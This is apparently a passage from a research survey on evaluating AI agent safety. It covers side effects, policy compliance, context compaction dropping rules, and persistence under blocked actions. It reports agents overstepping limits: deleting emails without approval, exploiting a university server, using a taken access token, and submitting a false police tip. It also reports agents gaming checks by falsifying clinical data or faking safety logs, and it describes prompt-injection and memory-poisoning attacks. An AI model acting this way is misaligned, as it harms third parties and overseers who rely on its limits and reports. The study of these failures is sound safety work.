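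The exact figures may be unreliable, because some changed sharply in a follow-up experiment. Chen and colleagues reran ten of the original cases for each of four risk types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 20% on direct prompt injection, down from 94% in the main results, and 60% on false assumptions, up from 6%. Ten cases is a small sample, but differences this large suggest that the model's behaviour varies considerably between runs or that the follow-up used different criteria.

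That follow-up is also the closest LPS-Bench comes to varying depth. It bundled groups of tool calls into reusable "skills", which probably shortens the chain of decisions an agent has to get right. With skills, safe rates for wrong-order cases rose from 70% to 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 40% to 80% for DeepSeek V3.2, and stayed at 70% for GPT-5.1. But in cases that required noticing what a user had left unsaid, GPT-5.1's safe rate fell from 70% to 10%. Skills change what the agent reads as well as how many calls it makes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

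### Making tasks longer on purpose

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* controls task structure more directly, but it measures only task success. Its benchmark, HORIZON, starts with tasks that agents can complete and extends them in one of two ways. Depth extension inserts steps that the agent can't skip, such as permission checks. Breadth extension joins independent tasks. The researchers collected over 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms.

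Success fell in all four areas, gradually at first and then sharply. On websites it collapsed when tasks were extended only slightly, while agents working on operating systems and databases held up for longer. The robot tasks had the clearest figures. The last row of the table gives the compounding formula's prediction for GPT-5, assuming each level adds one task and errors are independent.

| | Shortest tasks | Second level | Third level | Longest tasks |
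| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 41% | 26% | 7% |
| Claude 4 | 96% | 26% | 11% | 4% |
| Prediction for GPT-5 | 93% | 86% | 79% | 74% |

The formula was far too optimistic here. But the drop is not good evidence about dependency depth because the robot tasks used breadth extension. The agent also had to write its entire plan before the robot moved, so it never used a result to choose its next action. That is level 0 for dependency depth on the scale used for benchmarks. The experiment shows that these models struggled to plan longer sequences in advance.

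The operating-system and database tasks used depth extension, which comes closer to varying dependency depth. But a step can be necessary without requiring the agent to wait for its result. An agent could put several permission checks in one script and run them in a single turn, much as Huang and colleagues found with tasks that looked long but needed only a few turns. Adding steps increases dependency depth only if each one reveals something the agent needs to choose the next. HORIZON does not guarantee this, and the safety studies of split requests and long plans do not control for it either.

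## Side effects: changes to systems and people outside the task

In most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the agents touched no shared or outside system, so their mistakes could do little damage to anyone else. An agent with access to a company's servers or the public web can make the same mistakes and cause lasting side effects, meaning changes that the task did not call for.

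As a side effect of its task, an agent may destroy or alter something, such as a colleague's file, or send a message nobody asked for. It may also leave things behind, such as an unused administrator account or a program that keeps running and adding to the bill. Li and colleagues list destructive side effects as a type of tool misuse, alongside wrong inputs to a tool and irreversible actions taken without confirmation. A payment to the wrong account can be all three. But if a user asks for a fraudulent email and the agent sends it, the harm is not a side effect, because it comes from the task itself.

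### What makes a side effect serious

Most side effects are trivial. Running tests leaves temporary files, and opening an email marks it as read. How serious a side effect is depends mainly on whether anyone can reverse it, whom it affects, how long it goes unnoticed, and whether the agent had the authority to make the change.

Some side effects are easier to reverse than others. Someone who knows the old value of a setting can restore it in seconds. Restoring a deleted database from last night's backup loses the orders placed since then. Nobody can take back an email once its recipient has read it.

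How far side effects reach matters because the user chose to run the agent, but the other people it affects did not. A customer who receives a wrong invoice, for example, may not know an agent was involved and has no way to stop it.

A reversible change can become permanent if no one notices it in time. Suppose a storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days. If someone notices a deletion on day 2, they can undo it in a few minutes, but by day 31 the file is gone.

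Whether a change counts as a side effect depends on who has the authority to approve it. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel et al., 2024) ranks an organisation's policies above the user's preferences, and those preferences above the instructions for a particular task. Under this ranking, a user can't authorise an agent to publish code that company policy keeps private. The person asking may also have no authority. In one *OpenAgentSafety* task (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025), a fired employee asked the agent to make a private code repository public, and several models did so.

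Researchers studied side effects before agents ran on language models. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by maximising a numerical reward, a standard example was a robot that is rewarded for carrying a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way, because doing so doesn't reduce its reward. One proposed remedy was to subtract a penalty for change, so that the agent maximises *R* − *λd*(*s*, *s*₀), where *R* is the reward, *d* measures how far the current state *s* is from a baseline state *s*₀, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. The baseline is hard to choose. Using the starting state penalises the agent when other people change things, which gives it a reason to stop them. Using the state that would have come about without the agent requires predicting that state. The distance *d* is also hard to define, since a simple count of changed objects treats a broken vase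 the same as a moved chair.

### Three ways to look for side effects

Much the same problems arise when a scorer looks for side effects after a run. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a rounding bug in `invoice.py`. The tests won't run because the disk is full, so the agent runs `find /backups -size +1G -delete`, which deletes the only backup of the customer database. The agent then fixes the bug and reports that all the tests pass.

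The table shows what three scorers would report.

| Scorer | What it checks | What it reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End state of the task | Whether the invoice tests pass | Success |
| List of forbidden actions | Whether the agent ran `rm -rf` (a common deletion command) or deleted a database table | Success, no violations |
| Whole environment before and after | Every file that differs between the two snapshots | Success, with one unauthorised change: the backup is missing |

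The third scorer applies SABench's definition of collateral damage, *W* ∖ (*A* ∪ *B*), where *W* is the set of changes the agent made, *A* is the set the user authorised and *B* is bookkeeping. Here, *W* contains the edit to `invoice.py`, the deleted backup and some temporary files from the tests. The edit is in *A* and the temporary files are in *B*, so only the deleted backup counts as collateral damage.

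A list of forbidden actions would have caught the deletion if it had included any change to the backup folder. But a list covers only what its author thought of, and broad rules cause false alarms. A ban on `rm -rf`, for example, also flags an agent that clears its own temporary folder. Unlike a comparison of snapshots, a list can catch failed attempts and actions whose effects fall outside the snapshots, such as an email to a customer.

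The before-and-after comparison has gaps too. It misses temporary changes, so an agent could switch off a firewall for ten minutes and switch it back on, and the comparison would show no difference. It also misses cases where the agent read confidential data without changing it. Someone still has to decide what belongs in *A*, and reviewers might disagree about whether a request to fix a bug covers adding a new test.

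The comparison becomes harder when other people work in the same environment, because their changes also appear between the two snapshots. The scorer then needs either a log of who made each change or a second copy of the environment, run with the same outside events but no agent. The second copy is a practical version of the do-nothing baseline from older research.

The comparison would also show the same missing file if three other copies of the backup existed, because SABench's definition does not measure harm.

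### What a reset removes

Test builders usually reset the environment after each run so that results are comparable. Without a reset, a second run of the invoice task would start with free disk space and no backup to delete.

A scorer that takes its second snapshot before the reset can still detect the deletion, but the reset removes everything that would have happened later. The company loses nothing from the deleted backup until the main database fails, perhaps months afterwards. The test ends long before that, so a scorer that counts only actual losses would find none.

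Resets also prevent side effects from accumulating. Suppose one run in 20 leaves behind an unused administrator account. In a benchmark, each account disappears with its environment, and the unsafe rate is 5%. A company that runs the agent 1,000 times on the same servers would end up with about 50 of these accounts, any one of which an intruder could use. Later agents may also rely on what earlier ones left behind, for example by mistaking an abandoned test database for the live one.

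### ToolEmu and OpenAgentSafety

ToolEmu (2023) was an early attempt to measure harm from agents' tool use. Its tools were emulated, so there was no real environment to compare before and after. Human reviewers confirmed 68.8% of the failures it identified. If that share also held for the safest agent, that agent's failure rate would drop from 23.9% to about 16%, not counting any failures the benchmark missed.

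OpenAgentSafety uses real tools and local copies of workplace websites. Vijayvargiya and colleagues wrote 80 tasks by hand, expanded the set to 356 with help from GPT-4o, and tested seven models on it.

Each run has two scorers. A script checks the final state for specific unsafe outcomes, such as the deletion of a protected file. The language model GPT-4.1 reads the trajectory to catch unsafe attempts that left no trace in the final state. The scripts are closer to a list of forbidden outcomes than to a full comparison of the state before and after the run, so they would miss damage the task's author did not anticipate.

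The published unsafe rates, which range from 49% to 73% by the language model's judgement, cover only tasks in which the agent reached the point where something unsafe could happen. In 35% to 49% of all 356 tasks, the agent got stuck before that point, often because it couldn't log in or find its way around a website. The last column of the table converts the judge's rates into shares of all tasks.

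| Model | Unsafe when the agent reached the risk (judge) | Unsafe when the agent reached the risk (script) | Never reached the risk | Unsafe share of all tasks (judge) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 49% | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 52% | 35% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 33% | 45% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63% | 33% | 49% | 32% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 32% | 43% | 41% |

The models' ranking depends on which tasks are counted. DeepSeek-R1 was unsafe more often than GPT-5 in tasks where it reached the risk, but slightly less often across all tasks because it got stuck more. The first comparison is more useful to a company choosing between the two, since a better harness or an easier website could remove the obstacles that stopped DeepSeek-R1.

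The scripts and the judge also caught different things. For o3-mini, the scripts found damage less than half as often as the judge found unsafe behaviour, partly because some unsafe attempts failed. The two methods flagged Claude Sonnet 4 equally often, but not always for the same runs. In 15% of tasks, the judge rated its run safe when the script had found damage. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe such disagreements as rare, which seems to understate their frequency for this model.

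The judge's rates are probably too low. Two experts reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's runs and considered 72% of them unsafe, compared with the judge's 36%. The judge tended to treat a login error as the end of a run, even when the agent had got past it. It also tended to miss unsafe actions that the agent never described.

As in LPS-Bench, a model that resists malicious requests can still act unsafely on harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 3.7 acted unsafely in 30% of the vulnerable tasks where the user had malicious aims, and in 86% of those where the request was harmless and nobody else was trying to mislead the model. In one harmless task, GPT-4o wrote a secret access key directly into a company's code because that was the quickest way to make the program work. Because the request itself is harmless in such cases, training a model to refuse bad requests does little to prevent these side effects.

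### Completing a task without breaking a policy

ST-WebAgentBench has 375 tasks in three business web applications and 3,057 policies, such as asking the user before deleting a record or not inventing missing details. The main measure, completion under policy, is a version of the safe success rate that Dantas and colleagues prefer:

CuP = (1/*T*) Σ *C*ₜ · **1**[*V*ₜ = 0]

*T* is the number of tasks, *C*ₜ is 1 if the agent completed task *t* and 0 otherwise, and *V*ₜ is the number of policy violations. The term **1**[*V*ₜ = 0] equals 1 if there were no violations and 0 otherwise.

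Levy and colleagues tested three publicly available agents, all running on GPT-4o.

| Agent | Completed | Completed under policy | Completions that broke a policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% | 41% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 42% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 20% |
| Average | 24.3% | 15.0% | 38% |

WebVoyager broke policies in the smallest share of its completed tasks, but Levy and colleagues say this is because it rarely reached a situation where a policy applied. In all these figures, a task counts as a success if any of three attempts succeeded. When an agent had to complete the task and follow the policies in all three attempts, the rates fell to between 2% and 5%.

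Completion under policy also fell as the number of policies rose, from 18.2% with one active policy to 7.1% with five or more. Completion regardless of policy barely changed, so harder tasks probably don't explain the drop. However, these figures are hard to reconcile with the overall average of 15.0%, because tasks have about eight policies on average and most should therefore fall in the 7.1% group. Levy and colleagues may have counted "active" policies differently.

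The harness shows agents the policies at every step, so the benchmark tests whether they follow stated rules, not whether they avoid damage that no rule mentions. The agent that deleted the backup would earn full credit here unless one of its policies protected backups.

The benchmark also simplifies consent. When an agent asks permission, the simulated user always agrees, and the scorer checks only that the agent's message resembles a required wording. The benchmark therefore doesn't test what an agent does when the user refuses. Automatic approval may be more realistic than it sounds, though, since Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to take a single action.

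### Claude on real websites

All three benchmarks kept agents away from real systems, but some of Anthropic's own evaluations did not. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models running commands on other organisations' servers, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web-fetching tool.

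The best-documented case is a false tip to the Philadelphia police, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 had to generate and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

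On 18 July, the model reached a page with a form for tips about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. It asked the police to get in touch if the information was relevant, left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form.

On a mock site, a scorer would have counted this as a success, because the agent completed the form as an example task and broke none of its instructions. The invented text would have been harmless there, because nobody would have read it as evidence. As in the backup example, a list of forbidden actions failed because its writers had not anticipated this action.

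On the real site, the tip entered the police's records. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it there marked as spam and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The practical damage was small, but the tip had reached people with no connection to the test, and the model had no authority to present itself as a witness. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police more than a week later. If the tip had got past the spam filter, a detective could have spent much of that time on a false lead.

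Anthropic interprets the statement as example content, not an attempt to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. The empty contact fields fit that interpretation. If it is right, the case is less worrying as evidence about the model's intentions, but the police would have received the same false statement either way.

Claude also submitted forms to the US State Department. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, cite a department official who said that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Fortune reports that a model submitted forms to an unnamed government website instead of stopping before submission, which may be the same case. If so, the task required the agent to stop just before an action with real consequences.

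Other cases would be hard to detect by comparing the environment before and after. During a statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the required fee. The database could have been unchanged afterwards, even though the agency had lost the fee and control over who used its data. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university-hosted tool it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a flaw in a script on the university's server to run commands there. A scorer would need the server's access logs or the agent's trajectory to catch actions like these.

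Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact", and Bot Mutiny adds that none involved customer data as far as the company knows. That assessment seems fair for the cases with known outcomes, but Anthropic investigated its own models and withheld the names of most of the organisations affected. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations.

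The cases also can't be used to calculate an unsafe rate. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic did not disclose how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs were affected. Most of the cases came from a review that began in July with cybersecurity tests and later expanded to other runs with possible internet access. In October, Anthropic was still reviewing a much larger set of lower-risk transcripts, so more cases may emerge.

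## Horizon length: runs of hours, long contexts and lasting memory

Claude Haiku 4.5 needed only one web form to send the false police tip. In longer runs, an agent can also obey a rule for hours and then break it, even though nobody has withdrawn it.

### Four kinds of length

A run can be long in steps, tokens (the word fragments that models process), hours or sessions. An agent that waits overnight for a build takes only a few steps over many hours. Reading a large log can add 100,000 tokens in one step. An assistant that checks a calendar every morning may have only short sessions, but after a year it has had hundreds, connected only by its saved notes.

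Each kind of length carries its own risk. Tokens fill the context window and trigger compaction, while extra steps give the agent more chances to depart from its instructions. Over many sessions, the agent's notes can become out of date. Hours matter mainly because people and systems change while the agent is running.

Even safety tests that aim for length are fairly short. *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is designed to test agents on long tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6 took an average of 26 tool calls and 8.5 minutes per task. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that unfold gradually, over at most 20 turns. Capability tests have longer runs. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) uses three of these tests, including PostTrainBench, which gives an agent up to ten hours to train a small language model.

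| Kind of length | Safety tests | Long runs on record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps | 5 to 20 attack turns (AgentLAB); about 26 tool calls (WildClawBench) | Hundreds of rounds for one request (Codex) |
| Tokens | Usually 200,000 or fewer, even in tests of long contexts | Several hundred thousand on average (PostTrainBench and ProgramBench) |
| Hours | Limits of 5 to 20 minutes (WildClawBench) | Up to ten hours (PostTrainBench) |
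| Sessions | Usually one | 283 on one software project over 70 days (*Codified Context*) |

### How compaction removes a rule

Suppose the first message to the billing agent says "do not touch the staging database". Hours later, the harness compacts the conversation, and the model continues from its own summary. A good summary covers the goal, progress and next steps, but it can easily omit a rule that hasn't come up all afternoon. The agent can open a file to recover a forgotten detail of its code, but it can't recover the rule, which was only in the conversation.

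Salle and colleagues measured this on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program that it can run but whose code it can't read. The first message sets three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no submission that derives from or wraps the original. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The study tested four models released in 2026, but one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rarely used enough context to trigger compaction.

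About a third of the rules survived ten compactions. If each compaction had removed each remaining rule with a one-in-three probability, only about 2% would have survived ((2/3)^10 ≈ 0.02). A rule that makes it into the first summary may be more likely to make it into the next, because the model is then copying a short text. Differences between models could also explain the gap, since some dropped far more rules than others.

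For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 made no measurable difference to task scores, so a developer who checks only whether the work gets done would not notice that the rules were gone. Compaction also dropped rules in real coding sessions from SWE-chat, where it lost instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

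### Whether agents break the rules they lose

Losing a rule does no harm if the agent would behave the same way without it. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested this with ConstraintRot, a benchmark of nine rules such as "no purchases above $100". After the agent receives a rule and does some routine work, the harness compacts the conversation. The agent then gets a request that would break the rule. Chen tested seven models, including the 2026 models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini.

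No model broke the rule while it was visible. After compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs. The rate was 47% when they had never received the rule, so compaction undid well over half of the rule's effect. In a check on five of the models, which also included runs with an attacker, the models broke the rule in 38% of runs where the summary had dropped it and in none where the summary kept it.

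Compaction increased violations most for rules that a model could not guess. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as which cloud region to use, but by only 6 points for general norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models mostly follow the general norms without a reminder, so a benchmark that tests only those norms would miss most of the violations that compaction causes.

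Chen also edited the summaries directly. One model, GLM-5.1, broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back, which is strong evidence that the omission caused the violations. Chen rules out length as the cause because GLM-5.1 also obeyed the rule in an uncompacted conversation of 5,900 tokens, but that is far too short to show what happens at several hundred thousand tokens.

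The size of the effect depends on the harness. Chen used tight limits on summary length, and cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of rules that survived from 88% to 23%. A product that allows longer summaries may lose fewer rules. Violations rose by 50 points for rules that the user gave in conversation, while rules in the system message, which the harness left intact, lost none of their effect. An instruction that a user adds halfway through a task is therefore among the easiest to lose.

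### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant running on a Mac mini. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails anyway.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshot of the conversation. The agent was running commands to trash every email older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. A minute later she wrote "Do not do that", and by 6:03 she had typed "STOP OPENCLAW". It carried on until she ran to the Mac mini and shut down the agent's processes.

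Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which relies on one news report, says only that it tried to delete them.

Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction as a result. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, recounts that she had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox. In a post that Windows Central quotes, Yue said the workflow had been working there for weeks. The toy inbox was in effect a short safety test, which the agent passed.

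Yue's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. She had deleted the instructions she could find that told the agent to "be proactive", but said she might have missed one. AIChief, retelling TechCrunch's report, adds that the agent may have gone back to its instructions for the toy inbox, and that TechCrunch could not independently verify the details. The text of the compaction summary would show whether it still included her instruction.

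Compaction may explain why the deletions began, but it doesn't explain well why they continued, because Yue sent her orders to stop after the agent had already lost the first instruction. The harness is a likelier cause. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". Release notes from OpenClaw (2026) list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which Yue had typed, among the phrases that version 2026.2.24 added as ways to halt a run. This suggests that the earlier version did not recognise them as commands to stop.

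### Recreating the inbox failure

The case prompted Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) to build a similar test in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent a mailbox and the instruction "don't act until I tell you to", compacted the conversation once it passed 100,000 tokens, and then sent a message such as "continue". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025.

In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction to get approval, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it.

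Restating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have occurred because the summary had sometimes changed the task as well. In one session, the summary turned a request to suggest emails for deletion into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also built a broader benchmark, ConPACT, which places 15 constraints in long conversations. The compaction methods they tested kept only 17% of the constraints on average. GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model, did best, but the share it kept ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the kind of conversation. In one set of conversations, some methods kept about 90% of constraints at 10,000 tokens, but the share fell as the conversations approached 100,000 tokens.

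ConPACT's conversations are partly artificial. Its chat examples each join an average of 128 unrelated conversations, so a summariser could reasonably treat a rule from the first one as expired, even though the rule is worded to apply for the rest of the session. This stitching can't fully explain the low retention, because retention was also low in research runs that had not been stitched together. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints that real developers had written in GitHub issues.

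A summary can keep a rule that the model then ignores, and a model can follow a rule by luck. ConPACT therefore also measures effective retention:

ER = (*c*₁ − *c*₀) / (*c*₂ − *c*₀)

Here *c*₀ is how often the model makes the compliant choice when it has never received the rule, *c*₁ is how often it does so after compaction, and *c*₂ is how often it does so when the rule appears after the summary. If these were 50%, 60% and 90%, effective retention would be 0.25, meaning a quarter of the rule's effect survived. The open-weight models that wrote summaries all had an effective retention well below 1. The main version of this test has the model choose between two answers, so the inbox experiment is better evidence of what an agent would do.

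### Refusals beyond 100,000 tokens

A larger context window postpones compaction. Harnesses usually compact the conversation when the window is 90% to 95% full, so a model with a window of a million tokens would rarely have needed compaction in the runs that Salle and colleagues studied. But the model then has to work with a much longer conversation, which can also affect safety.

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to AgentHarm tasks, using random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles or descriptions of other tasks. They used the easiest versions of the tasks, which every model could complete without padding, so that a drop in performance would reflect the added text.

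Padding affected the models' refusal rates differently. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful requests without padding and about 40% with 200,000 random tokens. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the padding grew. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate changed less than those of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, although its results at 200,000 tokens are hard to interpret because Hadeliya and colleagues list its context window as 128,000 tokens.

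It is unclear how far Grok's refusal rate fell. The paper's abstract gives a rate of about 10% with 200,000 tokens of padding, but the main text says the rate halved, which would leave it at about 40%. Li and colleagues cite the study as showing shifts of 30% to 70%, and the top of that range depends on the abstract's figure.

Fewer refusals did not necessarily mean more harm. With 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok's score on harmless tasks fell to zero, so it probably could not have completed harmful ones either. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and some of its extra refusals may have come from trouble following the task rather than from detecting harm more often. The study is good evidence that a refusal rate measured on short prompts may not hold on long ones, but weaker evidence that long contexts make agents more dangerous.

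The study includes no models from 2026. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) covers 15 more models, but its contexts stop at 64,000 tokens, short of the range where Hadeliya and colleagues found the sharpest changes. Random padding also differs from an agent's real history, which is mostly its own work on the task.

### Small departures and stale notes

An agent's own actions become part of the text it reads at the next step. Suppose the billing agent skips a test because the test is slow, and nothing goes wrong. The conversation now contains an example of skipping tests, which makes the model more likely to skip the next one. After 50 steps, the agent may be working to a standard that nobody would have accepted at the start.

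Saved notes can carry old permissions into later sessions. If a user approves automatic refunds for one weekend and the agent records "refunds approved", another session may find the note months later without the date or the reason. Memory files survive compaction, so they preserve outdated permissions as well as useful rules, such as the one about getting approval first that Yue's agent saved after the deletions.

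AgentLAB measures both kinds of failure, but only when an attacker causes them. It has five types of attack and 644 malicious tasks in 28 environments, many of them from earlier benchmarks such as AgentDojo. In "objective drifting", the attacker plants text that gradually changes the agent's goal. For example, product descriptions might lead a shopping agent to favour certain brands even though the user asked for low prices. In "memory poisoning", the agent reads hidden text in emails, code or web pages and saves it as a fact about the user. A later request triggers the false memory.

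The table shows how often these two attacks succeeded, with and without a simple defence that repeats the user's request at every round.

| Model | Drift | Drift, request repeated | Poisoned memory | Poisoned memory, request repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 0% | 39% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16% | 10% | 67% | 43% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74% | 31% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 52% | 63% | 57% |
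| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 38% | 35% | 24% |
| Qwen 3 | 92% | 69% | 48% | 32% |

Repeating the request reduced drift in every model, which suggests that drift happens partly because the original goal loses influence as other text builds up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash resisted drift fairly well but were much more vulnerable to false memories, a weakness that a single-session test would miss. None of the six models came out in 2026.

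Jiang and colleagues also compared a planted instruction that appears once with one that unfolds over several turns. The attack's success rate rose from 2% to 22% against GPT-5.1 and from 63% to 80% against GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both versions every time. In the longer version, the attacker had more attempts and could rewrite each message after seeing how the agent responded, so the increase does not show that agents become less careful simply because a run is long.

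There is little evidence on agent drift or stale notes when no attacker is involved. The clearest figures on gradual change are for the human testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

### Real tools, one instruction

WildClawBench is closer to ordinary use in other ways. Its 60 tasks run in containers with real shells, browsers and file systems, inside harnesses that people use, such as OpenClaw and Claude Code. Ding and colleagues tested 19 models, including several from 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest overall, at 62.2%. Changing the harness shifted a single model's score by up to 18 points.

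These scores mostly measure ability, since only ten of the tasks concern safety. Those ten cover risks such as instructions hidden in documents, passwords left in a project's history and files the agent might overwrite without warning. The scorer checks the agent's record and changes to the environment. However, Ding and colleagues kept a task only if at least two models' scores on it differed by 0.2 or more. This filter makes the benchmark better at separating models, but it would remove a safety task that every model failed.

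WildClawBench gives the agent one user instruction, at the start of each run, even in the six social tasks, where simulated colleagues answer over several rounds. A run of 26 tool calls is also unlikely to fill a modern context window. The benchmark therefore can't show whether an agent would remember a rule it was given hours earlier or accept a change of plan partway through a run.

### Whether the gap remains

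Benchmarks now test whether agents lose rules during compaction, though Li and colleagues' survey had found none that did. Chen published ConstraintRot in June, Wang, Zhang and colleagues published ConPACT in August, and Salle and colleagues published measurements on much longer tasks in October.

The survey also found that no benchmark systematically measures how safety declines over extended use. This is still largely true. Chen's main experiment and the inbox test each measure behaviour after only one compaction. Salle and colleagues track rules through ten or more compactions, but only on two programming tasks, chosen partly because agents cheat on them less often than on others. Chen also cites a 2026 study by Gamage, which found that prohibitions weaken as a conversation gets longer, apparently even without compaction.

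Li and colleagues recommend following each agent for at least ten sessions to check for drift, outdated policies and the effects of accumulated memory, but none of these studies does so.

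## Environment feedback: errors, blocked actions and unclear signals

The longer an agent works, the more likely it is to meet an obstacle, such as a failed tool, a missing permission or an impossible task. A test in which every action succeeds can't show how the agent reacts to these obstacles.

### What agents get back from their actions

A mock email tool that returns "sent" for every request never gives the agent a reason to try another approach, but the billing agent's tools will give it several.

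If a request to the payment provider times out, the agent should usually try again. If the agent gets a "permission denied" message, somebody may have decided to keep it out, so it should ask for access rather than use a colleague's password it found in a configuration file. If the task is impossible, for example because the provider has deleted the old payment records, the agent should report this and not make up replacements.

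Some feedback is harder to interpret. A success message may be false, as with the billing agent's deployment command, so the agent has to check the result itself. The agent may also discover a server that isn't in its instructions. A successful connection shows that the agent can use the server, but not that it is allowed to.

### How persistence becomes a safety problem

Persistence makes agents useful because many errors are temporary. But each failed attempt leaves an agent with fewer permitted options. If it keeps failing and keeps trying, it may have only forbidden options left.

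A simple model shows why tests with working tools can miss this. Suppose that on each attempt the agent succeeds with probability *p*, gives up with probability *s*, or breaks a rule with probability *c*. Otherwise it tries again. The probability that the run ends with a broken rule is

*c* / (*p* + *s* + *c*)

The table uses invented figures, with *c* set at 2%.

| Agent | Solvable task (*p* = 30%) | Impossible task (*p* = 0) |
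| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives up fairly easily (*s* = 10%) | 5% | 17% |
| Persistent (*s* = 1%) | 6% | 67% |

The two agents look about equally safe on the solvable task. On the impossible task, the persistent agent breaks a rule four times as often as the other, even though both have the same chance, *c*, of breaking one on any single attempt. In practice, *c* probably rises as the permitted options run out, which would make persistence even riskier.

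### Targets that honest work cannot reach

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung et al., 2025) describes ODCV-Bench, which tests what agents do when they can't meet a target honestly. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial has to invite at least 50 eligible patients. The database holds 55 patients, but 25 have lab results just above the limit. An agent running on MiniMax-M2.7 claimed without evidence that those results were data entry errors and overwrote them with invented values that would pass the screening.

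Some of the benchmark's checking scripts are deliberately flawed. For example, a script may test only whether a safety log exists, so an agent can pass by creating a fake one. Such scenarios reach level 2 on environment feedback because a misleading result can look like success.

Li and colleagues tested 12 models, including several from 2026. The share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and was at least 25% for nine of the models. Four language models scored the runs with no human check, but at least three of the four agreed on 96.5% of the runs.

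Each scenario has one version that orders the agent to meet the target and another that only makes the target sound important. Across the 473 pairs with complete results, agents broke the rules in 34% of runs when ordered to meet the target and in 29% when only encouraged. Obedience therefore can't explain most of the violations. But the target is equally hard to reach in both versions, so the comparison doesn't show how often the same models would break rules if they could reach it honestly.

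The violations don't seem to come from ignorance either. When Li and colleagues asked the models to judge their own runs, the models recognised 247 of the 298 violations (83%). This was easier than recognising them during the runs, because the models had a written scoring guide and no target to meet.

Greater ability can help an agent find a forbidden route. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b broke the rules in 12.5% of cases where the smaller gpt-oss-20b did not, and the reverse happened in 5%. The larger model more often read the source code of its tools and exploited options it found there. But in the Qwen3.6 family, the larger model was safer.

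### Safety rules under pressure

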